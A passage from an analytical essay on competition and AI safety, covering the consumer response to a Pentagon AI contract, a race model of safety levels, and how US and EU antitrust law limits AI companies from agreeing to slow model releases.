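Sensor Tower's uninstall figures cover only the first four days, so they don't show how long the effect lasted. ChatGPT's total audience kept growing in 2026, which suggests the losses were small or new users soon made up for them. Claude may have benefited for longer, though the contract explains only part of its growth in the United States.

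The protest had some effect. Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. That change protects many of the people who could delete the app, but it does nothing for foreigners, who might have more to fear from the American military.

This case was also unusually easy for customers to act on. The deal was in the news, the issue was simple, and they could quickly switch to a free alternative from the company that had refused. By contrast, few people will hear about it when a provider shortens a safety test by a week.

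The Pentagon was a customer too, and competition worked well for it. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon found another supplier within days. Anthropic lost business because it refused to allow some uses that could harm outsiders, and the consumers who rewarded it could offset that loss only if there were enough of them.

### Why common rules help and how antitrust law limits them

A rule that applies to everyone can remove much of the penalty for caution. In the race model with two teams, full enmity and unknown capabilities, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and each has an average payoff of 0.25. If a rule required both to choose 1, each would still win half the time, but its average payoff would double to 0.5. With five teams, the payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.2. Every team would be better off under the rule, but no team has a reason to choose 1 if the others don't.

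Both leading companies now make a version of this argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal to require developers to show that their safeguards work before they exceed agreed limits on capability. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the first capability limit or what would count as passing the check. Amodei, who had long hoped that companies would compete on safety, now thinks they must also slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

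AI providers can't simply agree among themselves to protect people who are not customers. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to fix prices or limit output without considering the justifications for it. They could treat an agreement to delay better models as a limit on output. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits and harms to competition, so they give little weight to benefits for people outside the market.

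In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a similar argument about safety. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence. In its view, the argument that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress, and companies can't settle the matter by private agreement.

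Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. These are only allegations, but the case shows that antitrust law lets subscribers sue over slow progress without giving an equivalent claim to people who fear the next model.

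Amodei wants a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without legal risk. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of information about threats. Under the bill, one company could warn others about a new method of attack. Such a warning is much less likely to raise prices than an agreement on release dates.

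The companies may not need new legislation for everything they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes, which vary in protection and oversight, leave them more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether present law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Competitors can generally write technical safety standards together if the standards aren't a cover for fixing prices or excluding others. They can also lobby jointly for a law, even one that would restrict their own output.

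American officials are suspicious of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

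It is reasonable to suspect self-interest when a leading AI company proposes a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial races are dangerous but points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leading model on OpenRouter soon loses much of its share of revenue to rivals' newer models. If all companies released models half as often, the leader would probably keep its customers longer and have less reason to cut prices. An agreement on pace could therefore protect the public from a dangerous model and the companies from competition, and a court would find it hard to separate the two effects.

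Permission is no easier to get in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Even with permission, the companies might not reach an agreement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman presented three pacing proposals to employees, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every leading developer to accept one.

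Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't have to make a deal with each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for such a law. Legislators could require evidence of safety before a release and leave prices and product plans to competition. But providers would still influence the details, and tests that only the largest companies could afford would exclude newcomers. A national law also has limited reach. While American providers waited, a Chinese company could release an equally capable open-weight model that anyone with the hardware could run.
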